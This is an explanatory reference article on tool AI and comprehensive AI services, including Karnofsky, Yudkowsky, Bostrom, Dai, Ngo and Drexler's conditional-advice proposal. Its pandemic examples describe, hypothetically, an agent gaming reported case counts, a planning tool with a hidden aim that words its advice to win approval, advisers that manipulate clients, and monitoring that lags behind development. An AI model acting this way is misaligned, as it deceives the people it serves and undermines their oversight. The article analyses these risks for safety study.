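# Tool AI and Comprehensive AI Services: Safety That Depends on Human Institutions

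## What tool AI and comprehensive AI services are

Tool AI is an approach to advanced artificial intelligence in which AI systems supply information, designs or limited pieces of work on request, and people decide what to do with the results. Writers usually contrast it with AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions themselves. Comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a model published by the engineer Eric Drexler in 2019, extends the tool approach from single systems to a whole economy. In this model, many task-focused services together reach general superhuman capability, and one of those services develops new ones. Both ideas come from a debate about how to benefit from machines more capable than people without building one that acts on the world to pursue its own goals.

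Suppose a new respiratory virus is spreading, and a health ministry has a system that plans better than any epidemiologist. The staff ask it for plans, and it returns four, each with projected deaths, costs and a note on where the forecast is uncertain. One closes the borders for ten weeks. Another relies entirely on an untested vaccine that the system designed. The ministry debates for two days, chooses the vaccine plan, removes a clause on compulsory testing and issues the orders itself. No plan would have taken effect if the ministry had not acted. Human approval is the step at which people accept, reject or change a proposal before it takes effect, and in this arrangement every proposal must pass through it.

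The same ministry could instead instruct an AI agent to stop the pandemic. The agent would order reagents, hire laboratories, draft emergency rules, press officials to sign them, and change course when case counts rose. This would be much faster, because the agent would make hundreds of choices a day that the ministry would otherwise have to make. But if training had left the agent pursuing low reported case counts instead of health, it would use all its skill to lower them, perhaps by getting the testing stations closed. This is an example of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend.

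The planning tool takes no actions of its own, which leaves much less room for harm from misalignment but more room for harm from the people in the ministry. Ministers may pick the plan that spares their own voters, or trust a forecast they should have questioned. There is also a risk of misuse, the deliberate use of a working system to cause serious harm. For example, someone at the ministry may ask the system how to make a virus spread faster.

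### Tool and agent: the exchange of 2012

The distinction became a regular part of the AI safety debate after a charity review. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, a small research group worried about AI far beyond human ability. As he understood its case, such an AI would be an agent maximising a utility function (a numerical score over outcomes), so a good outcome depended on writing a function that matched what people want. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, objected that most software does not work like that. Google Maps, for example, plans routes far better than he could. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, without any motive to deceive him, and he decides whether to take it or change the settings.

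Karnofsky described the difference as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise a quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. The agent's second instruction is to execute A. The tool's second instruction is to summarise the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way and which other actions also score well. Karnofsky argued that programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate the two steps. A tool might still misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no motive to deceive, because neither of its instructions is to maximise anything in the world.

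Karnofsky had already answered three objections to this. Some people held that very capable AI would arise from a program rewriting itself, and that this process must produce an agent. He thought a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. Others worried that a tool would try to gather more data. He answered that it could treat its data as fixed and print a proposal for collecting more. The last objection was that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He conceded that someone might, and said the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That remedy depends on whoever has the authority to stop them.

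Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known researcher, replied the same year. His central point was that calling a system a tool describes its outward behavior but settles little about how it works inside. A useful planner must understand what the user wants, model the world, find good plans without examining every possible one, and explain the result. Each of these is a hard problem for an agent too. A planner might output a DNA sequence and report that it yields a protein that cures cancer, but no human could verify how the protein folds. If the designers then require plans that people find understandable, the program starts selecting output for its effect on people's beliefs. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that death is near and unavoidable, and the patient despairs and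 ends his life, so the answer alone has eliminated the disease at no cost.

*Tools versus agents*, another response to the same proposal, makes the point less dramatically. An effective plan usually reads as a list of dull steps (fund this laboratory, email that politician, run this algorithm) and seldom looks sinister, so the user depends on the tool's own summary to learn what the steps would achieve together.

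To some extent Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were arguing about different things. Withholding the execute step prevents accidents in which a machine acts before anyone has seen its proposal, but it doesn't protect against advice that is wrong, slanted or too complicated to check. Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought a good deal about what exactly people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but had not made much progress on stating it precisely.

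Part of Karnofsky's case is out of date. He pictured programs in which a person writes separate code for scoring possible actions and for carrying them out. A large language model, which learns its abilities from large amounts of text, has no such separation. The same model can answer a question or, once someone connects it to a computer and lets it run in a loop, carry out a plan. Whether it is a tool or an agent depends largely on how people set it up. From here on, "tool AI" therefore means a system that leaves the choice of action to people, however it works internally.

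### Bostrom's four types

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the possibilities more finely in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 15*, a summary written for a reading group on the book, lists his four types as oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. An oracle only answers questions. According to *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), oracles are attractive because they can influence the world only through their users. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on the world indefinitely, without waiting for approval, in pursuit of objectives that may be very long-range. A tool, in Bostrom's sense, is a system that its designers did not build to pursue goals.

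In the pandemic, the oracle would tell the ministry which districts to vaccinate first. The genie would carry out an order to vaccinate the capital and then stop. The sovereign would look after public health from then on, according to its own understanding of what is good for people.

Bostrom notes that each of the four types could more or less imitate the others. A genie can confine itself to answering questions, and an oracle can supply the blueprint for a sovereign. The types could ultimately bring about the same things, but people try to control them in different ways. Bostrom also notes that ranking them by safety is harder than it looks. The oracle seems the mildest, but people can misuse one that works exactly as intended. A system that waits for commands makes the outcome depend on whoever gives them, possibly a single person.

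*Superintelligence 15* also suggests that the four names reflect two separate scales: how far a system acts on its own preferences, and how much continuing say people have in what it does. A system can be low on both. For example, a program that reads scientific papers all day and writes popular science books, without trying to bring anything about, has no goals in the worrying sense and no supervision either. Nothing in the design of a system without goals guarantees that an attentive human supervises it, though much writing about tool AI conflates the two scales and assumes that one must.

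### How comprehensive AI services work

Karnofsky and Bostrom mostly discussed individual AI systems, while Drexler started from the industry that produces them. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, Drexler (2019) laid out the model as a chain of questions and answers. AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so AI can automate it step by step and then improve the process used to improve AI. If this continues far enough, it yields services for practically anything. Drexler's longer account is *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

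The basic unit of comprehensive AI services is the service. By a definition that Sotala (2020) records, a service must deliver a bounded result, using bounded resources, in a bounded time. Drexler's favourite example is translation, where the system receives a text, returns a translation and stops. Knowing history, psychology, geophysics and engineering makes a translator better, and a superhuman one might know more about the world than any person. But if its developers optimise it for both quality and efficiency, the optimisation will tend to remove any computation that doesn't help it translate. On this argument, great knowledge does not lead to great ambitions. Translation is a favourable example, since the task has a natural end and a reader can judge the result on the page. A pandemic plan concerns months of events, and the ministry will want to judge it by how those events turn out.

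The next step is to keep development apart from use. A separate process trains, tests and releases the translation program, and the finished product does not contain that process. This is already normal practice, since learning algorithms typically produce systems that do not contain those algorithms. The separation lets developers test a stable product at length before anyone relies on it, whereas a program that kept rewriting itself would soon make its test results out of date. It also lets developers pool experience, as when the makers of self-driving cars learn from millions of miles of driving a day across a whole fleet.

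Comprehensive AI services become general by including services that build other services. Drexler breaks development into tasks such as interpreting a request, asking for clarification, suggesting designs, testing them and monitoring what has gone into use. If progress in AI can automate human tasks in general, it can automate these as well. The result could be a runaway acceleration, or "intelligence explosion", and Drexler accepts that it might come fast. But he rejects the picture of one machine improving itself. In his account, the improvement happens across a shared stock of algorithms, training methods and tests, and no single system needs to be able to do everything. The collection is general because it can produce a competent service for whatever someone asks of it. In the slides, he says that the "C" in CAIS, for "comprehensive", plays the same role as the "G" in AGI, artificial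 general intelligence.

So the ministry would use several services instead of one general system. It would buy forecasts of the spread from one service and vaccine candidates from another, and pay a third to check both for mistakes. If it needed a model of how rumours travel in one province and none existed, it would order one from a development service. Some stages would need more human guidance than others. Drexler thinks basic research could run quickly with fairly little guidance, because better algorithms have no effect until someone applies them. Applications need close guidance, but he sees this as part of making a product people want and doesn't think it would slow development much.

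In Drexler's model, agents are one kind of product. He expects people to want systems that plan and act, and the services he describes include building stable, task-focused agents. Sotala notes that some agents count as services themselves if they learn from rewards and work in episodes with a definite end. Drexler argues that nobody needs an open-ended, self-transforming agent to reach general capability, because the service of developing new services already provides whatever such an agent would be good for. He concludes that the incentive to build one is small, but a firm or an army might still build one without needing it.

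Drexler called the framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The descriptive part is a prediction that AI will develop along these lines because doing so is convenient and profitable. The prescriptive part is a recommendation that developers keep to them because they are safer. If the prediction holds, developers give up little by following the recommendation. If they find general-purpose agents more convenient, the prediction fails and someone has to enforce the recommendation.

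Drexler acknowledges that AI services bring risks, including from bad actors, and devotes a chapter of his report to them. In the preface, he writes that his approach makes the question of what AI systems might choose to do look relatively tractable, while drawing attention to what humans might choose to do with the systems' capabilities. He later applies this distinction to the pursuit of power. Theorists of AI risk had argued that almost any ambitious goal gives an agent reasons to gather resources and protect itself. Drexler argues that these aims would only interfere with the work of a bounded service, but that the organisations using such services may well pursue them vigorously.

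### Human safety and the missing entry

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI and philosophy, calls the remaining vulnerability a problem of human safety, by which he means whether people's values and judgement stay sound when they gain new power, face new situations or are manipulated. AI safety researchers worry that a system may behave well in familiar conditions and badly in conditions its training never covered, and Dai raised the same concern about people. AI might give people power faster than their moral development can keep up with. It might also, while sincerely trying to help, produce an ethical argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

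In 2019 Dai compared the "success stories" behind different lines of AI safety research, the scenarios in which each line would contribute to a good outcome. One of his criteria was how much each story relies on human safety.

| Success story | What the AI does | Reliance on human safety |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign singleton | Takes over the world and runs it by a specification of human values | Low |
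| Pivotal tool | Performs one decisive but limited act, then stops for instructions | High |
| Corrigible contender | Acts for its users' short-term preferences and competes with other AI agents | High |
| Interim quality-of-life improver | Cures diseases and solves technical problems while world powers hold back more capable AI | Medium |
| Research assistant | Helps a leading project with its research | Medium |

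The ordering is uncomfortable for anyone who finds tools reassuring. The sovereign, the most alarming machine on the list, requires the least from people once it is running, though other rows show how technically difficult it is. The pivotal tool stops, and somebody must then decide what to do with an obedient, enormously powerful machine. In the discussion of Dai's post, one participant pointed out that a great many people and governments would want to get hold of a tool that had just shut down every rival AI project.

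Another reader thought the pivotal tool should be rated low on reliance on human safety, since he imagined highly competent and careful people building it. The reply was that the rating measures how much the plan depends on human safety, not how likely human safety is to fail. Careful builders make a damaging failure less likely, but the plan still depends on human safety just as much. Similarly, a ministry with a brilliant minister will probably choose a good pandemic plan, but the country is still relying entirely on the minister.

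Dai describes the ratings as subjective judgements, and the stories depend on different aspects of human safety, so two stories rated "high" may fail in different ways. He gave no separate argument for rating the quality-of-life story "medium". A plausible reason is that limited AIs give people less sudden power. But the story also makes the demanding assumption that governments will coordinate strongly to hold back everything more dangerous.

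Dai left CAIS out of the table because he found it hard to picture as a success story clearly enough to fill in its entries, and he was not sure that any safety researcher was aiming for it. The omission is understandable, because CAIS fits none of his columns. Like the pivotal tool, it leaves the large decisions to people. Its services are bounded, like the interim AIs, but together they are superhuman in every field, and the model leaves open who has access to them and who would stop a customer from ordering an agent. This reference is about what the missing entry should be.

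## Which risks go away without agents and which remain

In his preface, Drexler worried less about what AI systems might choose to do than about what people might choose to do with them. He takes the same view in his more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of his essays. It begins from the claim that intelligence is "a resource, not an entity". He argues that people can steer it through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas.

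The transfer argument is that taking agency away from AI systems moves the risk onto people. A disaster can start with an AI agent that pursues the wrong goal, or with people who use capable AI badly. If nobody runs AI agents, people still have equally capable AI, so almost all the remaining risk comes from how they use it.

*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay on how far existential risk from AI depends on agents, uses the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's distinction between two theses. The weaker thesis is that power helps with a wide range of possible goals. The stronger one adds that superintelligent agents will therefore pursue power. In a world without such agents, the stronger thesis doesn't apply, but the weaker one still applies to the organisations that use AI services.

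### Five risks in Drexler's report

The chapter on risks in Drexler's report has the title "The AI-services model brings ample risks", and it covers five of them.

The most familiar remaining risk is that someone uses the services to build a dangerous, misaligned agent. A customer could ask a development service for a system that is general, autonomous and able to modify itself. Drexler accepts that services would make this easier. Since many people dream of building such a system, he expects someone to succeed unless other people actively prevent it. He is partly reassured because the agent would arrive late, in a world that already had superhuman services for monitoring and defence and had less use for it.

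AI services could also empower bad actors. People already use AI to do intentional harm, and Drexler expects better services to help them in ways nobody has yet imagined. He also expects better services for detecting and defending against them. He doesn't estimate which side would gain more, which depends partly on how many people have access to the services.

Two of the five risks can arise without anyone acting maliciously. A disruptive service does what its buyer wants but threatens somebody else's job, business, privacy or military security. Both sides may have legitimate interests, so Drexler leaves these conflicts to politics, law and economics. A seductive service harms the people who welcome it. His examples are AI systems that make games more addictive, build comfortable filter bubbles and tune messages for appeal whether or not they are true. Requiring human approval does not prevent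 this harm, because the users approve every time. Drexler says that limiting it raises "potentially intractable" questions of values and policy, whereas he describes the choices of AI systems as "relatively tractable".

The remaining risk is that connected services start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. Of the five risks, only this one can arise without anyone choosing a harmful use or a dangerous product, and it is the main reason for the word "almost" in the transfer argument.

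Drexler lists kinds of risk but doesn't say how large they are. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide by a sympathetic reader, lists topics he says little about, including when people would still want agents despite having powerful systems that aren't agents, and how a world like the one he describes might go badly wrong. Without some idea of how large the risks are, it's hard to tell whether the transfer argument should reassure anyone.

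### A worked example

A simple calculation helps. Suppose that a catastrophe can come about in four ways over some period, with these probabilities:

- *m*, misalignment.
- *u*, misuse.
- *c*, coordination failure: rivals do together what each would have avoided alone, such as rushing out an unsafe system.
- *e*, mistaken human decisions: people who mean well choose a disastrous plan.

If the four are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is the product of the chances of avoiding each one. The probability of catastrophe is therefore

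1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *u*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *e*).

The following numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves. With or without AI agents, *u* is 3%, *c* is 3% and *e* is 2%. The value of *m* is 10% with agents and 1% with tools. With agents, the total is 1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 17%. With tools, 0.99 replaces 0.90 and the total is about 9%. The human share is *u* + *c* + *e* divided by the sum of all four risks, which is 8/18 with agents and 8/9 with tools. The table also includes some values of *m* in between.

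| Misalignment risk (*m*) | Total probability of catastrophe | Human share of the summed risks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (agents) | 17.0% | 44% |
| 5% | 12.4% | 62% |
| 3% | 10.6% | 73% |
| 1% (tools) | 8.7% | 89% |

The human share of the risk has doubled even though the total has almost halved, because the three human risks add up to 8 percentage points in both cases. Dependence on people can therefore grow while the danger shrinks. The exchange about Dai's ratings depended on the same distinction between dependence and danger. The objection that tool AI leaves everything to people concerns the 89% human share. Anyone who makes it still has to show that the 9% total risk is too high, or that another plan would lower it.

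The share does matter for deciding what to work on. Suppose better institutions halve all three human risks. The total then falls from 17.0% to 13.6% with agents, and from 8.7% to 4.9% with tools. The reduction is between three and four points either way, but it is only a fifth of the total risk with agents and more than two-fifths with tools. Perfecting the tools so that *m* reached zero would only lower the 8.7% to 7.8%.

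It is unrealistic to assume that the failures are independent. Mistaken decisions and coordination failures will tend to occur together, because a government that ignores expert advice is probably also bad at keeping treaties. But if the individual probabilities stay fixed, tools are still safer than agents, however the failures are related. The chance of at least one failure is always between the largest individual probability and the sum of them all, which is 10% to 18% with agents and 3% to 9% with tools.

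A more serious weakness is that the example holds the human risks fixed, so their share rises only because misalignment risk falls. In practice, the human risks could change too. When an agent no longer makes hundreds of choices a day, officials have to make them, and *e* may rise. Somebody also has to stop everyone else from running agents, and that effort can fail, which may raise *c*. But *u* might fall, because a terrorist with a tool still has to carry out the plan himself. If the human risks rose enough, they would cancel the gain from lower misalignment.

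The claim that almost all the remaining risk is human also depends partly on how failures are classified. Suppose that governments agree to use only tools, but one laboratory breaks the agreement and releases a misaligned agent. This is both a coordination failure and a case of misalignment, and the formula should count it only once. The numerical example includes it in *c* because the plan permits only tools. If it were included in *m* instead, 1% would look far too low.

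### Ngo's objections

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) doubted that a world of services would be as free of agents as Drexler expected. He agreed with Drexler that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. His main objection is that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

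Ngo first argues that weak services are hard to combine because many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his critique, for example, he relied on a general impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and which kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see which service would store that impression, or how it would pass it on to a service that writes essays. He accepts that an advanced AI may consist of modules, but he thinks it would be uncompetitive to require people to specify the modules, or even to understand them. Systems that learned a whole task, from raw input to final result, were already outperforming systems with stages that people had designed. And if nobody knows what task each module performs, calling it a service means little. One could equally call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would still be dangerous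 in all the usual ways.

Even if people do manage to divide the work, something still has to decide which services to use for a new task and combine their results. Ngo calls this an overseer. It would need superhuman planning ability and a broad knowledge of the world, and it would probably have to run for as long as its plans took to carry out. If it pursued a goal, it could use all the other services to reach it. Drexler's safety argument depends on limits to each service's results, resources and time, and those limits would be weakest for the overseer, the most influential part of the system.

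Ngo also expects people to leave the process. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy, or on another AI's way of carrying it out, the firm has no reason to keep one. The firm may then merge its AI services into one system and tell it to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

Drexler's report gives a partial answer on dividing tasks. A driving system that learned only from roads might not expect a child to run after a ball, which is rare on roads and common in playgrounds. A component that had learned about children elsewhere would supply that knowledge. In cases like this, specialised parts improve performance and make the system easier to inspect. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too. If so, they disagree only about whether such an overseer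 could compete with a unified one, which argument alone can't settle.

The evidence since 2019 is mixed. Ngo thought that if many services needed similar abilities, it would be more efficient to put them in a single system. Large language models have largely confirmed this, since the same model can translate, summarise and write code. But he also thought that general intelligence would probably come from learning by interacting fairly freely with a world, as it did for humans, whereas language models gained most of their abilities by predicting text. Combining many abilities in one model doesn't by itself give it an open-ended goal.

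Ngo also thinks that, if both kinds of superintelligence existed, the kind made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe. In the worked example, he accepts that *m* falls. But he thinks the arrangement won't last. He expects someone eventually to build unified agents, which would overtake the services because they had a more efficient structure and worked harder at improving themselves. He doesn't want to rely on global coordination to prevent this, since people are generally bad at it, so he tentatively advises technical researchers to concentrate on agents. Modest progress on a larger risk can do more good, since cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, more than the four and a half removed by cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths.

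The best reply to the claim that agents must eventually win depends on superhuman services coming first. People would then have time to build defences before any dangerous agent existed to oppose them, and Drexler argues that this preparation could constrain such agents later. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that governments would use the time well, and Ngo's doubts about coordination apply to that too.

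### How much misalignment is left

In the worked example, the human share of the summed risk reaches 89% only because the risk from misalignment falls to 1%. If that risk fell only to 5%, misaligned machines would account for more than a third of the sum, and it would be wrong to say that "almost all" of the risk comes from humans.

Drexler gives a reason to expect some misalignment to remain when he writes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, or between agents and non-agents in general. A translation program is clearly a service and a machine that pursues money without limit is clearly an agent, but systems that plan a day ahead, remember their users or hire other services fall in between. If agency comes in degrees, a plan to avoid it may succeed only partly. Drexler also accepts that developing services could inadvertently produce agents with problematic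 goals.

Connected services could cause the same problem without any single service being at fault. Suppose the health ministry uses one service to forecast infections, another to distribute tests and a third to write public guidance. Every month, a development service adjusts all three and keeps the versions that were followed by a fall in reported cases. None of them has the goal of lowering reported cases. But after a year, most tests may be going to districts where they find few cases, while the guidance subtly discourages people from getting tested. This resembles what the misaligned agent did when it got the testing stations closed, even though no agent is involved.

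Drexler calls this kind of tendency a "tropism", as when a plant bends towards light, and insists that a system with tropisms is not an agent with a will. If the ministry's services have merely drifted, they have no plan to resist correction, and an official who notices the pattern can change what the development service rewards. But the pattern will be hard to notice because the reported figures will look excellent. Drexler recommends studying how to design stable and transparent systems, and using theories of agents to predict what connected services might do.

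Researchers disagree about how far such drift could go. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that AI systems will evolve by natural selection, which would give them drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich examine how much natural selection can explain about advanced AI. Drexler argues in *The Resource Frame* that training differs fundamentally from biological evolution. AI developers can copy a useful design from one another at once, whereas bats can never borrow the wings of birds. He says that current systems show "responsive agency", applying intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role, because developers optimised them to perform tasks and not to survive. His argument is persuasive about how developers train a single model, but weaker for a market of services, where customers decide which products last and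 may keep using a product because they find it hard to give up.

A single tool might also have a hidden aim. Suppose developers train a planning tool by rewarding plans that work. A plan to end an epidemic has to survive strikes, shortages and mutations of the virus, so training favours systems that keep pursuing a goal and find ways around obstacles. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, describes how training selects among "cognitive patterns", computations inside an AI that influence its actions, and strengthens some of them. Different patterns could produce equally successful plans. The tool might work out what the ministry wants and plan for that, or it might pursue low case counts for their own sake and word its advice to get the ministry's help. Developers who see only the plans and their scores can't tell which kind of tool they have trained.

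Limiting the tool to advice doesn't reduce the risk much either. An epidemic plan made in March is out of date by April, so a ministry using the tool returns every week with new figures and asks what to do next. If it follows the advice each time, the ministry and the tool together pursue one goal for months, with the tool choosing the steps.

But skill at planning doesn't prove that a system has aims. A chess commentator can find Black's best move while hoping that White wins. Drexler also points out that developers can limit a system without understanding its inner workings. They can restrict the information it receives, restart it from a saved state so that it retains nothing, test its parts separately and have independent systems criticise its plans. A hidden aim would be much harder to pursue from week to week if the tool retained nothing and the ministry supplied a written record that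 the ministry's staff could read. Drexler thinks that collusion between the tool and its critics would be fragile and easy to disrupt. All these measures cost money and are somewhat inconvenient, so they lower *m* only where someone insists on them.

Nobody has measured how much misalignment remains, and informed people disagree about it for reasons that evidence could change. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. They then looked for the root disagreements between optimists and pessimists, meaning those that did not follow from other disagreements. About 40% were over causes, 26% over forecasts and only 11% over values. The main division was over whether AI is an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate or a process whose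 capabilities and failures go beyond what they foresee. One podcast is a narrow sample, and the study doesn't try to judge who is right, but its findings suggest that experiments on what training produces could narrow the disagreement.

Even a tool with a hidden aim needs a person to accept its plan, so it can do harm only if that person misses what is wrong with the plan. The misalignment that remains in tools is therefore partly a human risk.

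## Human approval of superhuman advice

When an AI adviser is far more capable than the person who approves its plans, that person's chance of noticing a bad plan depends on how they worded the request, how much time they have to check the answer, and whether developers trained the system to inform people or to persuade them.

### From request to approval

Suppose the pandemic has reached three cities and the health minister wants a plan for the next two months. To write the request, her staff first need to know which outcomes matter and which limits no plan may break. If they ask for the fewest deaths by the end of June, a plan that only delays the deaths until July fully meets the request. Nobody is likely to catch the mistake later, because everyone will compare the plans with the request.

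The planning tool then searches a huge number of possibilities and returns four. The staff need to know enough about epidemics to ask what is missing, such as a plan that pays sick people to stay at home. This is hard if the four plans look varied but share a wrong assumption about how the virus spreads. A poor selection can also determine the choice in advance if three plans are so unattractive that only the fourth is politically possible.

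Each plan comes with a statement of its harms and risks, and the staff have to understand what it leaves out. A forecast of 4,000 deaths might mean that about 4,000 people will die, or it might be the average of a 90% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 10% chance of 31,000. A minister who reads only the average will treat these two cases as the same. The statement may also omit harms that nobody asked about, such as missed cancer screening.

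The staff must also find mistakes in plans they couldn't have produced themselves. They can redo a calculation, try the vaccine on volunteers, or compare the tool's earlier forecasts with what happened. But if a plan depends on how a frightened public will behave in week six, no test will show in time whether the plan is right. The staff then have to judge it by whether the reasoning sounds right, and a system that writes well can make faulty reasoning convincing.

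The minister has to weigh deaths against lost schooling and income when she chooses a plan. Whether her priorities are right is a separate problem. She also needs to be able to reject all the plans. If they arrive on a Friday evening, when the hospitals are filling up and the ministry has nothing else prepared, she will approve one whatever she thinks of it.

After approval, someone with the authority to stop the plan has to compare events with the forecast. The ministry must have recorded that forecast beforehand, and the figures must come from a source other than the services carrying out the plan. Even then, that person may act too late, because half the country may have had the vaccine by the time a rare side effect shows up in the figures.

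### Participation, guidance and monitoring

In this example, everything waits for the ministry. Drexler argues that automated research doesn't always have to wait for people, and he distinguishes three ways they can be involved. Participation means performing one of the steps, which can hold up the rest. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, for example by measuring how well new components work in practice. Monitoring means watching information flow, resource use and the abilities of finished components, so that people can intervene if something looks dangerous. Guidance and monitoring happen outside the research loop, so neither has to slow it down.

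Drexler answers the worry that developers will cut people out of AI research to go faster. He argues that people would need to participate only where they had something to contribute.

The weak point is the speed of monitoring. Suppose a development service produces a new version of an algorithm every hour, and a safety inspection takes a week. By the time the inspectors report on one version, there are 168 newer ones. The inspection hasn't delayed the research, but it protects people only if developers don't use any version until its inspection is finished. Drexler leaves the details of monitoring to later safety research.

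The argument covers only basic research, whereas the pandemic plan is an application, and approving it is a form of participation. Drexler expects leaders to keep this role in large strategic decisions. He argues that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and that strategy seldom has to change within seconds. Under time pressure, a leader could look over the options and quickly choose one on instinct. But that expresses a preference without checking any of the options, so the outcome depends almost entirely on how honestly the system describes its plans.

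### Conditional advice

Drexler has a proposal for keeping those descriptions honest. It turns on a small difference in what developers optimise an advisory system to do.

Let *V* be the value of the result if the client carries out a plan, *V*₀ the value if the client does nothing, and *p* the probability that the client accepts the plan. If developers optimise the system for results, its average score is

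*V*₀ + *p*(*V* − *V*₀).

The system can raise this score by finding a better plan, which increases *V*, or by making the client more likely to accept, which increases *p*. Suppose that doing nothing counts as zero and a vaccine plan would save 10,000 lives. The ministry has a 40% chance of accepting the plan if the report is honest and a 90% chance if the report plays down the side effects, so the honest report scores 4,000 and the slanted one 9,000. A worse plan can also score higher than a better plan that is described honestly. A plan that would save only 6,000 lives but has a 90% chance of being accepted scores 5,400.

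Developers could instead optimise the system for results assuming the client accepts the plan, which makes the score *V*. The vaccine plan then scores 10,000 with either report, and the worse plan scores 6,000. Since *p* is no longer part of the score, influencing the client's choice does not raise it. Drexler suggests that such a system should offer several options with different mixtures of cost, benefit and risk, without pushing the client towards any of them.

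The conditional score removes a reason to mislead, but a clear, honest report scores no better than a slanted one. Developers therefore still have to reward accuracy separately, for instance by comparing forecasts with results.

The result also assumes that whether a plan is accepted is unrelated to how well it will work, which is not true of real records. If ministries tend to accept lockdown plans when an outbreak is already fading, the accepted plans will have excellent results. A system trained on those records could improve its score by wording its reports to attract ministries with fading outbreaks and put off the others. To avoid this, developers would have to use simulations or randomised trials to estimate what each plan would do regardless of who accepted it.

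Repeated advice causes a different problem. If the score counts deaths over a whole year and the ministry returns every week, this week's advice can affect the score by changing the ministry's later decisions. A report that leads the minister to stop asking questions could raise the score even though the system gains nothing from her accepting this week's plan. Developers can prevent this by scoring over short periods or by treating later decisions as fixed, but this makes the system worse at planning ahead.

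Drexler concedes that competition may reward manipulation even if developers use the right score. Suppose two firms train their planning tools conditionally, and one tool happens to write more confident reports. Ministries prefer that tool, so its maker keeps the style in the next version and the rival firm copies it. The customers have selected for a higher *p*, even though neither firm trained its tool to increase it. Drexler compares the result to news, where the stories that attract the most attention are often false. He expects that as the technology advances, the leading concern will be people using AI to deceive on a large scale for profit and power.

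### How persuasive AI is

AI systems are already better at persuasion than people who do it professionally, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The people being persuaded were 6,923 online survey participants. The expert persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the policy issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved participants' agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI increased donations by an average of 21 pence, and professional fundraisers increased them by 7 pence.

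The advantage came largely from volume. The AI wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were also bad at detecting inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

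Unlike these participants, a health ministry can take days over a decision, consult specialists and hold someone responsible for mistakes. Knowledge alone may not help much, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and still 5.4 among those who knew more. AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading matters less for approval, because a minister who later changes her mind will already have signed the plan.

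The ministry could impose the same limit the researchers did and accept only short reports at a pace its staff can follow. It would lose some useful information, but the staff would have a better chance of checking each claim.

### Review capacity

Most approvals are more routine than a national pandemic plan. Suppose a ministry's AI services produce 1,000 proposals a day, such as changes to clinic schedules, drug orders and public notices, and 1% of them contain a serious flaw. Suppose also that reviewers catch 90% of the flaws when they spend thirty minutes on each proposal, but only half when they spend two minutes. These rates are invented. The table shows what happens when the number of proposals grows tenfold.

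| Proposals a day | Time on each | Staff hours | Flawed proposals caught | Flawed proposals passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 minutes | 500 | 9 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2 minutes | 33 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 30 minutes | 5,000 | 90 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 2 minutes | 333 | 50 | 50 |

At 1,000 proposals a day, careful review takes about 63 people working eight-hour days. At 10,000, it takes 625. If the ministry keeps its 63 reviewers, they have three minutes for each proposal and will probably let through nearly fifty flawed ones a day, up from one. Even with 625 reviewers, ten get through. To return to one a day, the reviewers would have to catch 99% of the flawed proposals, or the services would have to produce a tenth as many flawed proposals.

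Careful review is worth the time when the flaws it catches could do enough damage. At the lower volume, the extra 467 hours catch four more flawed proposals, or about 117 hours for each. That much time is justified to catch a wrong vaccine dose, but not a misprinted clinic notice. Reviewers should therefore sort proposals by the harm they could do if they were wrong, though this requires someone to know the potential harm before reading them closely.

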